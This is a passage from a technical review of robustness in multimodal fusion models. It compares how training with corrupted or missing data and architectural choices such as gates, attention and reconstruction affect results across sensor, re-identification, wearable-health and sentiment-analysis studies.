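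### Why clean data leaves the weights undecided

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, analysed a linear model that helps to explain why clean training fails here. Two sensors each carry some information of their own, and both also carry a shared part. Suppose the quantity to predict is

y = z₁ + z₂ + 10z₃,

where only the first sensor measures z₁, only the second measures z₂, and both measure z₃. A model that simply adds up its inputs can take the shared part from either sensor, with weights g₁ and g₂ that sum to 10. On clean data every such split predicts y perfectly, so clean data cannot favour one split over another.

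The splits give different errors once a sensor becomes noisy. If independent noise of variance 1 affects all of sensor i's measurements, the expected squared error is 1 + gᵢ². With weights of 1 and 9, the error is 2 when the first sensor is noisy and 82 when the second is. An even split gives 26 in both cases. Training on examples with one noisy sensor at a time, and minimising the worse of the two errors, leads to the even split, which cuts the worst-case error from 82 to 26 without changing the architecture.

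A rule that could detect the noisy sensor would do better still, because it could take the whole shared part from the other sensor and leave an error of only 1. In this small example, then, training and architecture can both reduce the error. But the adaptive rule also fits clean data perfectly however it handles a noisy sensor, so it can learn the right response only from noisy training data, which Alam's clean-trained gate did not have.

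The kind of noise used in training also matters. When the information unique to one sensor matters more than the information unique to the other, training with noise on both sensors at once makes the model divide its reliance between them differently than training with noise on one at a time, and leaves it less robust when a single sensor fails. Kim and Ghosh therefore designed training procedures that degrade one source at a time and alternate degraded batches with clean ones. They also proposed a new fusion layer. In a self-driving car detector that combined a camera with LiDAR, either method made the system robust to noise on one source and preserved its performance on clean data.

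### Training only the selector

Alam's matched pair of gates does not fully isolate the gate's effect, because the projections, the gate and the classifier all trained together on top of frozen encoders. Some of the 0.240 may come from the classifier having learned to classify degraded DINOv2 features, rather than from the gate's weights.

Bertin-Johannet and colleagues removed this ambiguity by freezing more of the model. In their system, each modality's encoder writes into a shared vector space, the "global workspace", from which decoders can reconstruct any of the modalities. They first trained the workspace on clean data, mixing the modalities with random weights. They then froze it and trained classifiers on its output for clean data. Finally, they froze the classifiers, corrupted the inputs and trained only the selector, the attention mechanism that sets the modality weights. Any improvement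 at this last stage must come from better weighting of the modalities, because nothing else can change.

The experiments used two data sets, Simple Shapes and MM-IMDb. Simple Shapes describes geometric figures by image, text and a list of attributes, and training corrupts two of the three with random noise. The MM-IMDb task is to predict a film's genres from its poster and synopsis, and training corrupts one of the two. The strongest noise reduces accuracy on Simple Shapes to chance, but four stacked corruptions on MM-IMDb reduce performance by only 7 percent. On both data sets, the selector learned to give less weight to more heavily corrupted inputs. The correlation between weight and corruption was −0.64 on Simple Shapes and −0.29 on MM-IMDb.

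Bertin-Johannet and colleagues also fine-tuned the two rival systems end to end on noisy inputs, so the selector's advantage cannot be due to exclusive access to degraded data. The rivals were the 2017 gated unit and DynMM, which uses a gate to choose between several ways of fusing. On Simple Shapes, they had 20 to 25 times as many trainable parameters as the selector. The selector still did better at most corruption levels not seen in training, though no system performed well at them.

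However, the selector's result could be due to freezing. The rivals differ from the selector both in design and in how much of the system could adapt to the noise. A network that adjusts all its parameters to one noise level may become too specialised, and the selector could not do this because its workspace was frozen. Training the 2017 gate on the same frozen workspace, with only the gate's parameters free, would settle the matter. Without that comparison, the result is as much evidence for freezing as for attention.

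Other tests changed something apart from the noise level:

- On a new task, the selector trained on one classification task and then worked with classifiers for other tasks. Its improvement over random weights was as large there as on the task it had trained on.
- With a new clean modality, one of the three inputs in Simple Shapes was always noisy during training but could be the clean one at test time. The selector lost less than 5 percent in accuracy. Both rivals did much worse, even after their classifiers had received extra training under the new conditions.
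- With an extra modality, the selector trained on two inputs and then received a third. It down-weighted the third when it was noisy about as well as it did the familiar ones. This works because one shared set of parameters computes the keys for all modalities.

None of these tests uses a type of corruption that was absent from training. Simple Shapes always uses Gaussian noise, and MM-IMDb draws its training and test corruptions from the same collection. The selector is therefore robust to new severities, tasks and modalities, but it is unknown how it responds to new types of corruption.

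The random-weights control also can't separate the effect of the selector's structure from that of its training on corrupted inputs, because random weights have neither. In a second experiment on MM-IMDb, with undamaged test inputs, learned weights raised the macro-F1 score, which averages performance over genres, from 60.4 to 65.3 with one pair of encoders and from 50.0 to 53.5 with another. This doesn't separate the two effects either, because the selector had trained on distorted images and synopses with masked words.

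Freezing the rest of a system shows which part produced a gain, but not whether another design in its place would have gained as much. It also reveals little about the separate effects of parts trained together. Thai and colleagues, whose repair modules sit on a frozen detector, trained two branches of their system jointly for one benchmark. The system raised mean precision under corruption from 62.2 to 63.2, and they explicitly declined to attribute the gain to either branch. Zhang and colleagues froze the encoders of Grace-BEV while its router and fusion block warmed up, but unfroze everything for the last phase, so their final scores do not isolate the router's effect.

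### Six fusion designs, with and without augmentation

An older study, *Fusion for Visual-Infrared Person ReID in Real-World Surveillance Using Corrupted Multimodal Data* (Josi, Alehdaghi and colleagues, 2023), includes the kind of comparison that Alam's lacks. Its task is re-identification, which means finding the same person again in images from other cameras. Each example pairs an ordinary image with an infrared one. The researchers trained six fusion designs on three data sets, each with and without degraded examples.

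Two of the six designs simply join or add the features of the two images. A third, MAN, is a gate much like Alam's, with two weights from a softmax over the joined features. Two more, MMTM and MSAF, use attention to rescale individual feature channels inside the encoders. The sixth, MMSF, is the paper's own proposal and has one stream for each kind of image and a third for the two combined.

The augmentation pasted patches of random pixels onto both images and sometimes blanked one image entirely. The tests used 20 corruptions of the ordinary images and 19 of the infrared ones, including blur, rain, snow, fog and compression. Noise appeared in both the augmentation and the tests, but most of the test corruptions were new. In one test, both images were corrupted, with each corruption chosen independently. The table gives mean average precision on that test before and after augmentation.

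| Data set | Concatenation | Gate (MAN) | Three streams (MMSF) | Interaction, gate | Interaction, three streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYSU-MM01 | 25.0 → 63.4 | 27.8 → 63.5 | 22.2 → 65.2 | −2.7 | 4.6 |
| RegDB | 21.7 → 61.9 | 29.0 → 62.2 | 32.6 → 76.5 | −7.0 | 3.7 |
| ThermalWORLD | 30.4 → 56.1 | 29.1 → 59.2 | 30.9 → 62.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

Augmentation improves these designs by 26 to 44 points, far more than switching between designs does. It also changes their ranking. On SYSU-MM01, the gate ranked first of the six without augmentation and fifth with it, while MMTM rose from last to third. On RegDB, the gate's lead over concatenation shrank from 7.3 points to 0.3. Comparing only clean-trained models would therefore have favored the gate over concatenation on both data sets, although choosing it gives almost no benefit when training with augmentation.

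The pattern is the opposite on ThermalWORLD, where the gate was the worst fusion design without augmentation but beat concatenation by 3.1 points with it. The gate may help more here because it can discount the data set's very poor infrared images, but this is a guess from one data set.

The three-stream design shows that architecture can still matter after matched augmentation. On RegDB, it led concatenation by 10.9 points before augmentation and 14.6 after. I would discount this lead somewhat, for two reasons. The RegDB version is a larger model because it runs a complete third encoder. Josi and colleagues also compared fusion positions on corrupted evaluation data, and on RegDB the choice of position changed the result by up to 2.5 points on a different corrupted test. Neither the model's size nor the choice of position seems enough to explain 14.6 points, although a concatenation model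 of the same size would have been a useful control.

The advantage also depends on the damage. When Josi and colleagues added snow to the infrared images in SYSU-MM01 and left the visible-light images intact, the augmented three-stream model, MMSF, scored 47.0 and MSAF scored 81.8. A model that used only the visible-light images scored 86.7. Two of MMSF's three streams receive the damaged image, and MMSF can't reduce their weight, whereas attention can.

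These results suggest how Alam's missing scores might have turned out. In both studies, when trained on clean data, vision-only models beat fusion models under heavy damage, though Josi and colleagues found this on only two of three data sets. After augmentation, every fusion design in their study overtook the vision-only model. On SYSU-MM01, the vision-only model also improved from 32.2 to 52.4 with an augmentation method made for single images, while concatenation improved by 38 points. At least one of Alam's baselines would probably have gained from degraded training too, but the tasks are too different to predict by how much.

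### Beam prediction without a gate

Hosseini and colleagues' comparison of designs for choosing radio beams is only partly matched. They trained early fusion (stacked raw inputs) and late fusion (joined features) with and without sensor dropout, which blanks a whole sensor at random.

On intact inputs, dropout lowered the early design's share of exactly correct beams from 0.49 to 0.47 and raised the late design's from 0.48 to 0.50. Which design did better thus depended on the training, as in re-identification, but the differences are small. The late design also had an extra loss term for each sensor and more than twice as many parameters.

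Training with sensor dropout helped both designs considerably when sensors were missing. But early fusion was trained with one sensor blanked at a time and late fusion with one or two, so the published comparison cannot show which design benefits more from dropout. Only late fusion was trained with the fuller recipe, which adds partial damage such as blur, because that design had performed best beforehand. The benchmark table compares the outside systems, some of them much larger transformers, on clean data only.

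The most useful evidence for this question comes from a plain concatenation model, which has no gate to weight the sensors. Hosseini and colleagues removed one sensor at a time and measured how far the predicted probability of the correct beam fell. After training on degraded images, the drops were smaller and more even across the three sensors, so the model had learned to depend less on any one of them. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports something similar for cameras and LiDAR on cars. An unweighted average of the two feature maps did better overall than the other fusion operators tested, and training on a mixture of both sensors, LiDAR alone and cameras alone improved robustness to the loss of a sensor.

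## Wearable sensors: an advantage that vanished under matched exposure

Alam never retrained the simpler design on degraded data. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues retrained theirs, but at first on far fewer corrupted examples than their new model received. The mismatch was easy to miss because both models had trained on the same kind of corruption, applied with the same probability.

BioSync is a small network that combines summary measurements from wearable devices into a health-risk score. One version is meant to identify people with mild cognitive impairment. It takes 22 features from four modalities: six for heart-rate variability, six for electrical brain activity, six for movement and sleep measured at the wrist, and four for speech. Another version, for type 2 diabetes, takes only five features from two modalities: heart rate, breathing and stress in one, and steps and sleep in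 the other.

The baseline is logistic regression on the concatenated features. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ. BioSync includes the same calculation as one of two parallel paths:

ŷ = σ(w_deep·z + w_wide·x + b).

Here x is the list of concatenated features, so w_wide·x + b is the logistic regression. The other term, w_deep·z, comes from a small attention block, which turns each modality's features into a vector of eight numbers, adds a learned vector called the fusion token, and updates each vector using the others. The fusion token's final state is z. With four modalities, the whole network has 1,119 parameters. Setting w_deep to zero turns BioSync into the baseline, so BioSync can represent anything the baseline can, but it may still do worse on new data because it has more parameters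 to fit.

### The simulated patients

The robustness tests use two synthetic cohorts of 360 profiles, each split evenly into a healthier and a sicker group. Every profile has a hidden severity between 0 and 1, which averages 0.25 in the healthier group and about 0.65 in the sicker one. Each feature is a linear function of severity plus random noise. For example, one measure of heart-rate variability is 65 − 22 × severity, plus noise with a standard deviation of 9, so the group averages differ by about 9, or roughly one standard deviation of the noise.

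The results are in AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sicker profile a higher score than a randomly chosen healthier one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 180 profiles in each group form 32,400 such pairs, so a gain of 0.01 means the model ranks 324 more pairs correctly.

Because the features vary linearly with severity, a linear model should be hard to beat on clean data. With four modalities, BioSync scored 0.928 and logistic regression scored 0.926. With two, BioSync scored 0.814 and logistic regression scored 0.823. Any advantage for BioSync would have to come from how it handles degraded input.

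### Three corrupted copies against 500 passes

In the corruption test, the experimenters replaced one randomly chosen modality with high-variance noise in between 0% and 50% of the test profiles. During training, each modality had a 0.3 chance of being replaced in the same way. An earlier version of the paper described this augmentation as identical for the two models, and therefore attributed any difference at test time to how the models used it.

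However, BioSync trained on far more augmented data than the logistic regression baseline. It trained for 500 epochs, or passes through the data, with new corruption in each one. The experimenters fitted the baseline once, on three corrupted copies of the training set. Five-fold cross-validation leaves 288 profiles for training, so BioSync trained on 144,000 corrupted examples and the baseline on 864.

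Three copies cover few of the ways sensors can fail. The chance that a given modality is the only corrupted one in a copy is 0.3 × 0.7³, or about 0.10. Most profiles in the baseline's training set therefore never appeared with only their brain signals corrupted, for example, while BioSync was trained on each profile in that condition about 50 times.

Few copies also let a model fit accidents of the noise. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) and *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015) contrast training on M corrupted copies with minimising the expected loss over all possible corruptions. A simplified case shows the difference. Suppose a linear model has an error of r on a clean example, and each copy adds independent noise ε of variance s² to every feature. The average squared error over M copies is

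r² − 2r(w·ε̄) + the average of (w·ε)²,

where ε̄ is the average noise over the copies. With infinitely many copies, the middle term vanishes and the last one becomes s²‖w‖², a penalty on large weights. With three copies the middle term is still there, and training can reduce it by choosing weights that suit those particular noise values. Its typical size falls with the square root of M, so it is nearly six times smaller with 100 copies than with three. Logistic regression uses a different loss, and BioSync's corruption replaces features instead of adding noise to them, but the same thing can go wrong.

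When the baseline had three copies, BioSync led by 0.008 to 0.018 AUC in the four-modality cohort. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues then gave the baseline 100 copies, and the difference fell to between −0.003 and +0.001. They attribute the earlier advantage to unequal exposure. One hundred copies are still fewer than 500 passes, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion because the baseline had already caught up.

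### The advantage that survived

In the two-modality cohort, BioSync kept an advantage of 0.025 to 0.053 AUC at corruption rates of 0.2 to 0.5, even against the baseline with 100 copies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues did not establish why. In the earlier version of their paper, they noted that corrupting one of two modalities damages a larger share of the input than corrupting one of four. A model that can discount damaged input might therefore have more room to help, but this explanation is untested.

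A related possibility is that BioSync benefits from being nonlinear. Logistic regression applies the same weights to every profile, so an extreme value moves its score equally far whether it is genuine or caused by corruption. A nonlinear model can learn that extreme values are usually noise. If nonlinearity is the reason, an ordinary small neural network without attention might do as well when trained on the same corrupted copies.

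There is also some reason to doubt the size of the advantage. In the earlier version of the paper, BioSync had no consistent lead in this cohort. It was ahead by 0.024 at a corruption rate of 0.3 and behind by 0.016 at 0.4. Giving the baseline more corrupted examples should reduce BioSync's lead, so the larger and steadier advantage in the revised paper may partly reflect other changes to the experiment or chance differences between runs.

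### A second implementation

The same team wrote a second implementation of the four-modality experiment and tested it with three kinds of artifact. In scenario A, bursts of interference linked to physical activity affect the heart and brain signals together. In scenario B, bursts affect each modality independently. Scenario C replaces a whole channel with noise, as in the original test. The bursts follow a Markov process, in which the chance of interference depends on whether it was present a moment before, so it comes in runs. The team set the strength of the bursts so that logistic regression would lose about 0.1 AUC in scenario B at an artifact burden of 0.3.

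BioSync's advantage did not reappear in any of the three scenarios in the second implementation, so the corrected result is less likely to depend on a quirk of the original code. The second implementation did not cover the two-modality cohort, so it provides no evidence about the advantage that remained there.

Another simulation removed modalities instead of filling them with noise. When each modality had a 0.5 chance of being lost, BioSync scored 0.833 and logistic regression 0.825. An even simpler design, which fits a separate logistic regression to each modality and averages the scores of those that remain, reached 0.838. BioSync performed the same whether its attention skipped the missing modalities or they were filled with zeros.

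### Attention that stayed even

One argument for BioSync was that attention would give less weight to a bad sensor. Instead, the weights from the fusion token to the four modalities stayed close to 0.25 each and did not consistently fall for the corrupted one. By comparison, inverse-variance weighting would give the corrupted modality a weight of only about 0.04 if noise tripled its standard deviation and left three equally informative modalities intact.

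The attention weights did not reflect each modality's usefulness either. Across seven simulated scenarios, the experimenters removed one modality at a time and measured the resulting loss of AUC, which ranged from slightly below zero to 0.041. Average attention weights stayed between 0.249 and 0.251. Their rank correlation with the losses ranged from −0.32 to +0.32, depending on the scenario.

Training settings explain much of the evenness in the weights. Longer training, another optimiser and a sharper softmax all made the weights vary more from one profile to the next, but AUC stayed about the same or fell, in one case from 0.874 to 0.769. In the same seven scenarios, the linear path alone scored nearly as well as the full model, so the attention path had little influence on the ranking. The weights in Alam's gate did shift with image quality, but that gate had no linear path around it.

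Attention did help in a cohort where the answer depended on whether the hidden heart and brain signals had the same sign. Neither signal is informative alone, and logistic regression cannot represent their product. BioSync beat logistic regression by 0.034 AUC with 360 profiles and by 0.043 with 1,440. But a tuned ordinary neural network did better, scoring 0.975 with 1,440 profiles against BioSync's 0.935.

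### Telling the model which sensor is bad

In one of the scenarios, each modality in each profile has a 0.35 chance of being degraded, which triples the standard deviation of its noise. The simulation also supplies a quality reading for each modality, close to 1 for an intact sensor and close to 0 for a degraded one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues first added these readings to the inputs of BioSync's attention block, which had no effect. They then built a variant with a gate on each modality in the linear path. It multiplies that modality's contribution by

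2σ(γ + δq̃),

where q̃ is the rescaled quality reading and γ and δ are learned. The gate starts at 1 and can move anywhere between 0 and 2.

This gate did track reliability. Its rank correlation with the true state of the sensors was 0.78, compared with 0.24 for the attention weights and 0.82 for the quality reading itself, which contains some noise. The table shows how the models ranked profiles in this scenario.

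| Model | Receives quality readings | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No | 0.781 |
| BioSync | No | 0.783 |
| Logistic regression, readings as extra features | Yes | 0.775 |
| BioSync, readings added to the attention inputs | Yes | 0.782 |
| BioSync with gates, average of five networks | Yes | 0.837 |
| Logistic regression with gates | Yes | 0.845 |
| Average of separate logistic regressions, weighted by quality | Yes | 0.844 |

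The fair comparison is between the two logistic regressions that receive sensor-quality readings, because gated BioSync has these readings and plain logistic regression doesn't. These two regressions train on the same degraded profiles, but the one that uses the readings as gates scores 0.070 higher than the one that uses them as extra features. An extra feature can only move the total score up or down, while a gate changes how much the other features count. The gain is an effect of architecture under matched exposure, and it doesn't require an attention mechanism.

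The experimenters added the gate after their first attempt to use the readings failed, so the design might suit these data only by chance. They later fixed the gate's settings and tested it on newly generated profiles, where gated BioSync scored 0.850 and an ungated logistic regression that also received the readings scored 0.791. The gate is less reliable when a modality matters only through an interaction. In simulations that combined degraded sensors with the heart-brain interaction, the gate's correlation with true reliability dropped to between 0.11 and 0.15. The gate sits on the linear path, so a modality with no effect of its own gives it almost nothing to learn from.

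### From simulation to real recordings

The synthetic cohorts make the task easier than it is in practice. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues compared the simulated group differences in the two-modality cohort's five features with those in real smartwatch data from 31 healthy people and 39 with type 2 diabetes. The real differences were smaller for every feature. Daily steps, for example, differed by 0.08 standard deviations in the real data and 0.55 in the simulation. Neither model could reliably separate the real groups, with an AUC of 0.527 for BioSync and 0.584 for logistic regression, so these recordings can't confirm the advantage that survived in simulation.

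The gate has no support from real data yet either. The team predicted in advance that it would help most when the wearer's wrist was moving a lot. In two sets of stress recordings, it changed AUC under those conditions by −0.005 and +0.007, and both 95% intervals included zero. The test was weak because the quality reading was a simple function of wrist motion, which the models already received as an input.

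The main corruption test replaces modalities with the same kind of noise in training and testing, so it does not measure robustness to unseen degradation. The training data were often more heavily damaged than the test data. With four modalities, about 35% of training copies would have two or more corrupted modalities, while no test profile had more than one.

A separate experiment on real recordings comes closer to an unseen test because the experimenters trained the models on unaltered recordings and removed modalities or added noise only at test time. Across 12 combinations of task and damage, gated BioSync lost less AUC than logistic regression in six. Its clearest advantage came with strong noise added to wrist recordings of people under stress, where it lost 0.084, compared with 0.135 for logistic regression. With half the modalities removed from recordings of people with Parkinson's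 disease and other movement disorders, it lost 0.009, compared with 0.004 for logistic regression.

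## Sentiment from text, audio and video with missing data

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues could trace BioSync's lead to unequal exposure to corrupted examples because they knew which ones each model had trained on. Research on multimodal sentiment analysis has a common test for missing data, but the 2024 comparison that several later studies build on does not specify what data the competing models were trained on.

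### The task and the erasure protocol

The task is to estimate how positive or negative a speaker is from the words, voice and face in a short video clip. MOSI contains 2,199 YouTube clips, 686 of them for testing, and MOSEI contains 22,856, with 4,659 for testing. Sentiment scores in both range from −3 to +3. SIMS contains 2,281 Chinese clips from films and television series, with scores from −1 to +1.

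Models predict a score on the continuous scale. Seven-class accuracy is the share of predictions that match the true score after both are rounded to whole numbers from −3 to +3. On MOSI's test set, a model that always predicted "weakly negative", the most common class, would get 22.7% right.

In *Towards Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Data*, Zhang, Wang and Yu (2024; not the Grace-BEV team) tested eight models on all three data sets. They erased a random share of each modality, so an erasure rate of 0.3 removed 30% of each. They replaced each missing word with a placeholder for an unknown word, and missing stretches of audio and video with zeros. Each model's overall score is its average over ten rates, from 0 to 0.9.

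### How LNLN works

The new model in that comparison, the Language-dominated Noise-resistant Learning Network (LNLN), extends an earlier design, ALMT, in which text guides the use of the other modalities. LNLN adds components for cases where the text itself has gaps.

1. Small encoders turn each damaged modality into eight vectors of 128 numbers.
2. A completeness check estimates w, the share of the text that survives. Its training label is one minus the erasure rate, so a sentence with 30% of its words erased has the label 0.7.
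3. A generator builds a proxy for the text features from audio and video. A second network tries to tell proxies from real text features, and the generator trains to fool it.
4. LNLN mixes the two as w × text + (1 − w) × proxy. If 60% of the words are missing and the check is accurate, the proxy gets a weight of 0.6.
5. The corrected text features supply the queries for attention over audio and video, and a final network predicts the sentiment from the result.
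6. A reconstructor tries to rebuild the original features of all three modalities from the damaged ones. Its error is an extra term in the training loss.

The completeness check is a kind of gate, with the advantage that it is trained directly on labels for how much damage there is. Steps 2, 4 and 6 also depend heavily on the training data. Without erased examples, the completeness label is always 1, the proxy should get almost no weight, and the reconstructor only has to copy intact features.

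### The ablation as a test of the question

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of LNLN one at a time, and in a separate run removed the erased data from training. The table shows averages over the ten erasure rates. Mean error is the average distance between predicted and true scores, so lower is better.

| Version | MOSI, seven-class accuracy | MOSI, mean error | SIMS, three-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
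| Full LNLN | 34.26 | 1.046 | 57.14 |
| No completeness check or proxy | 33.94 | 1.049 | 58.30 |
| No reconstructor | 33.94 | 1.054 | 58.29 |
| None of these three parts | 29.54 | 1.104 | 54.00 |
| Concatenation instead of text-led fusion | 33.22 | 1.084 | 56.06 |
| No erased training data | 30.11 | 1.105 | 53.09 |

LNLN scores 34.26 on MOSI, compared with 31.30 for the best rival, an older model called MMIM. Without erased training data, LNLN's score drops to 30.11. When it trains on erased data but lacks the completeness check, proxy and reconstructor, it scores 29.54. Both versions fall below MMIM, so LNLN needs both the augmentation and the modules to take the lead.

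This pattern suggests a positive interaction. The ablation lacks one cell, the stripped model trained on clean data. Since LNLN is ALMT plus the removed parts, ALMT's published result of 30.30 is a rough substitute if ALMT trained on complete data. The interaction is then

34.26 − 29.54 − 30.11 + 30.30 = 4.91 points.

On these figures, the new parts lower accuracy by 0.19 after clean training and raise it by 4.72 after training with erasure. The exact size of this interaction is doubtful because ALMT ran from its own code with its own settings. But the sign doesn't depend much on this substitution, because the interaction would be zero only if the missing cell were 25.39, which is lower than any of the seven rivals scored.

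Most of the gaps are large compared with the reported variation between runs. Over three seeds, LNLN's seven-class accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.17 points, averaged over the erasure rates. If the other versions vary as much, the standard error is about 0.96 points for a difference between two versions and 1.35 for the interaction. The drops of 4.15 points without erased data and 4.72 without the modules are more than four standard errors. LNLN's lead over MMIM is about three standard errors, although Zhang and colleagues reported no spread for MMIM. The 0.32 points lost by removing either part alone could easily be chance.

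Oddly, removing either part alone does little harm, but removing both lowers the score by nearly five points. The same thing happened on SIMS, where removing either one slightly raised three-class accuracy and removing both lowered it by 3.14 points, so a single unlucky run is unlikely to explain the pattern. Perhaps the model needs some extra training signal about what is missing, and either part can provide it.

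The proxy probably doesn't help in the way its design suggests. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the text from MOSI, LNLN scored 18.80 with both audio and video, and the same with only one of them. If the proxy recovered much sentiment from voice and face, these scores should differ and exceed the 22.7 that a constant answer would get.

Other measures give weaker support for the interaction. On two-class accuracy (positive or negative only), the full model scored 72.55 on MOSI, the stripped model 71.98 and the clean-trained model 70.62. On SIMS, the clean-trained model scored slightly higher than the full model on the same measure.

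### What the rivals trained on

Zhang and colleagues don't state whether the seven rival models trained on incomplete data. They ran six from a shared code library, MMSA, and the seventh, ALMT, from its own public code. Two of their remarks suggest, but don't establish, that most of the rivals trained on complete clips. They describe most of them as designed for complete data, and they explain two rivals' strong results at low erasure rates by saying that models trained with noisy data usually lose some accuracy when there is little noise. However, one rival, TFR-Net, was built to reconstruct erased features, so its usual training presumably includes erasure.

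The results at individual erasure rates are consistent with unequal exposure to erasure during training. MMIM beat LNLN by 45.92 to 44.56 with nothing erased, but LNLN led by 33.92 to 28.23 at a rate of 0.5. Training on erasure would produce this pattern against rivals trained on clean data, but so would a better design for missing data. It is therefore unknown how much of the 2.96-point lead comes from architecture.

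The methods were also tuned unequally. The six competing methods from MMSA used its default hyperparameters, while Zhang and colleagues report results for nine combinations of loss weights for LNLN. Accuracy on MOSI ranges from 32.24 to 34.26 across these combinations, and the headline figure is the highest. Using the average of the other eight, 33.04, would reduce LNLN's lead over MMIM to 1.74 points. A reimplementation of 19 fusion methods, partly on the same data sets, addresses this problem by tuning the methods under one protocol.

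Zhang and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint separately for each type of metric. A model's reported accuracy and mean error can therefore come from different checkpoints, and a user who deploys only one may get neither. They don't specify whether they used validation or test scores to choose. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If scores varied independently between checkpoints with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten would exceed the average by about 1.5 points and the best of 100 by about 2.5. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still favour models with longer or less stable training.

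The published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, seem to contain an error. With the text removed from MOSEI, LNLN and several rivals all had a two-class accuracy of 71.02%, which is what a constant answer of "not negative" achieves. The weighted F1 of that answer is

0.7102 × (2 × 0.7102) / (1 + 0.7102) = 0.5899,

and the rival Self-MM has exactly this figure, 58.99%. LNLN's figure is 83.06%, which is what the calculation gives if predictions and true labels change places. LNLN's lead in F1 over Self-MM and similar rivals is therefore not reliable evidence for its design.

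### The 2026 reruns

Choi, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Modalities via Semantic-aware Completeness based Reconstruction*, reran LNLN, the seven competing models and two newer ones from public code. During training, they erase each modality at a rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They describe this as the general training setting but don't explicitly confirm that every baseline was trained this way. For each of three seeds, they chose the checkpoint that performed best on validation data at an erasure rate of 0.5. The table compares four of the models on MOSI across the two studies.

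| Model | Seven-class, 2024 | Seven-class, 2026 | Two-class, 2024 | Two-class, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNLN | 34.26 | 31.36 | 72.55 | 70.00 |
| MMIM | 31.30 | 30.67 | 69.14 | 70.19 |
| ALMT | 30.30 | 29.57 | 70.40 | 71.51 |
| TFR-Net | 29.54 | 28.22 | 68.15 | 70.88 |

LNLN's lead over MMIM in seven-class accuracy shrank from 2.96 points to 0.69. LNLN fell from first to fifth of the original eight models in two-class accuracy, behind ALMT, the design it extends.

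On seven-class accuracy, six of the seven rivals scored lower in 2026 than in 2024, and the gap closed because LNLN lost 2.90 points. Switching from complete to erased training data would be expected to raise the rivals' scores, so the drop points towards the checkpoint rule or some other change in the protocol. On two-class accuracy, four of the seven rivals improved, which is consistent with better exposure to erasure. Choi and colleagues changed several things at once, so the reruns can't separate these causes.

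Choi and colleagues' own model, TCMR, defines completeness differently from LNLN. LNLN uses the share of words that survive erasure, which is a poor measure of how much sentiment survives. If only "love the" is left of "Kids are gonna love the film", LNLN's completeness is one third, although most of the sentiment remains. For TCMR, Choi and colleagues train a text classifier on complete sentences and use the probability it gives to the correct sentiment class after erasure. In this example, that probability is 0.86.

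TCMR scored 32.80 on MOSI's seven-class measure, 1.44 points more than LNLN. On MOSEI, it scored 47.27, slightly below the 47.36 of an older model, CENet. On SIMS's five-class measure, it scored 31.15, below LNLN's 32.17 and well below the 34.91 of another older model, TETFN. The gain over earlier designs is small and depends on the data set.

Two further runs suggest that even the gain on MOSI is only partly architectural. With completeness labels based on the erasure rate, TCMR scored 30.39. With the new labels but all parts trained together, rather than alternating between the completeness estimator and the rest, it scored 29.68. Each of these changes to the training procedure lowered the score by more than TCMR's lead over LNLN, although the network kept the same modules. Replacing TCMR's new proxy generator with a simpler one, an architectural change, lowered the score by 1.49 points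 on MOSI and 1.22 on MOSEI.

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report somewhat larger leads in *MSRGF*, which uses a different reconstruction design. If audio is missing, for example, their model estimates it once from text and once from video, then uses the differences between the estimates when combining them. Averaged over erasure rates from 10% to 90%, its two-class accuracy was 74.1% on MOSI and 80.5% on MOSEI, 1.7 and 1.9 points above the strongest rivals. These leads can be attributed to architecture only if the rivals trained on the same erasure and used equally good text encoders.

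The ablation avoids that problem because it compares versions of one system. Removing the separate estimates lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on MOSI and 2.6 on MOSEI, while removing either of the other two modules lowered it by 1.0 to 1.6 points. Zhuang and colleagues do not report how much these differences vary across seeds, so the smaller ones may be noise.

### Contiguous gaps and small effects

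Real interruptions usually remove a continuous stretch, such as several seconds of sound, rather than scattered moments. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) studied this kind of damage using 4,850 clips from MOSEI. Its model, RM-Net, marks missing positions and uses a gate that accounts for how much of each modality is missing. During training, the model processes each batch once intact and once with gaps in most of the clips.

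They removed one component at a time and trained every version with five seeds. The table shows the mean validation error, averaged over the patterns of missing data.

| Version | Mean error ± standard deviation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Full RM-Net | 0.5970 ± 0.0046 | |
| No masking augmentation | 0.6065 ± 0.0071 | 0.0095 |
| Concatenation instead of the gate | 0.6026 ± 0.0092 | 0.0056 |
| No loss for consistency between intact and damaged clips | 0.6023 ± 0.0059 | 0.0053 |
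| Text only | 0.6014 ± 0.0068 | 0.0044 |

Removing the augmentation hurt most, but all the effects are comparable to the variation between seeds, and Kong and colleagues claim no significant effect for any single component. If the seeds are treated as independent, the effect of augmentation is about 2.5 standard errors and the effect of the gate is about 1.2. The augmentation result is suggestive at best, because it is one of four comparisons and comes from the data that guided the design. An increase of 0.0095 is also tiny on a scale from −3 to +3.

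As with LNLN, training RM-Net without damaged examples removes more than the augmentation. It also disables the losses that compare the intact and damaged versions of a clip, so the 0.0095 includes any benefit of those losses. The table has no concatenation model trained only on clean data, so we can't tell from it whether the gate would help without the augmentation.

The last row shows that dropping both audio and video lowers performance about as much as dropping the gate. Similarly, removing either one from LNLN lowered its seven-class accuracy by only about 0.7 points. This matters for all of these sentiment studies, because a good result under erasure on these data sets may reflect how well a model handles incomplete sentences more than how well it combines modalities.

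### Tests outside the training damage

The main tests of LNLN and TCMR use the same kind of erasure as training, at rates within the training range. In the sentiment experiments described above, no model trained on erasure is tested on spelling errors, transcription mistakes or recorded background noise.

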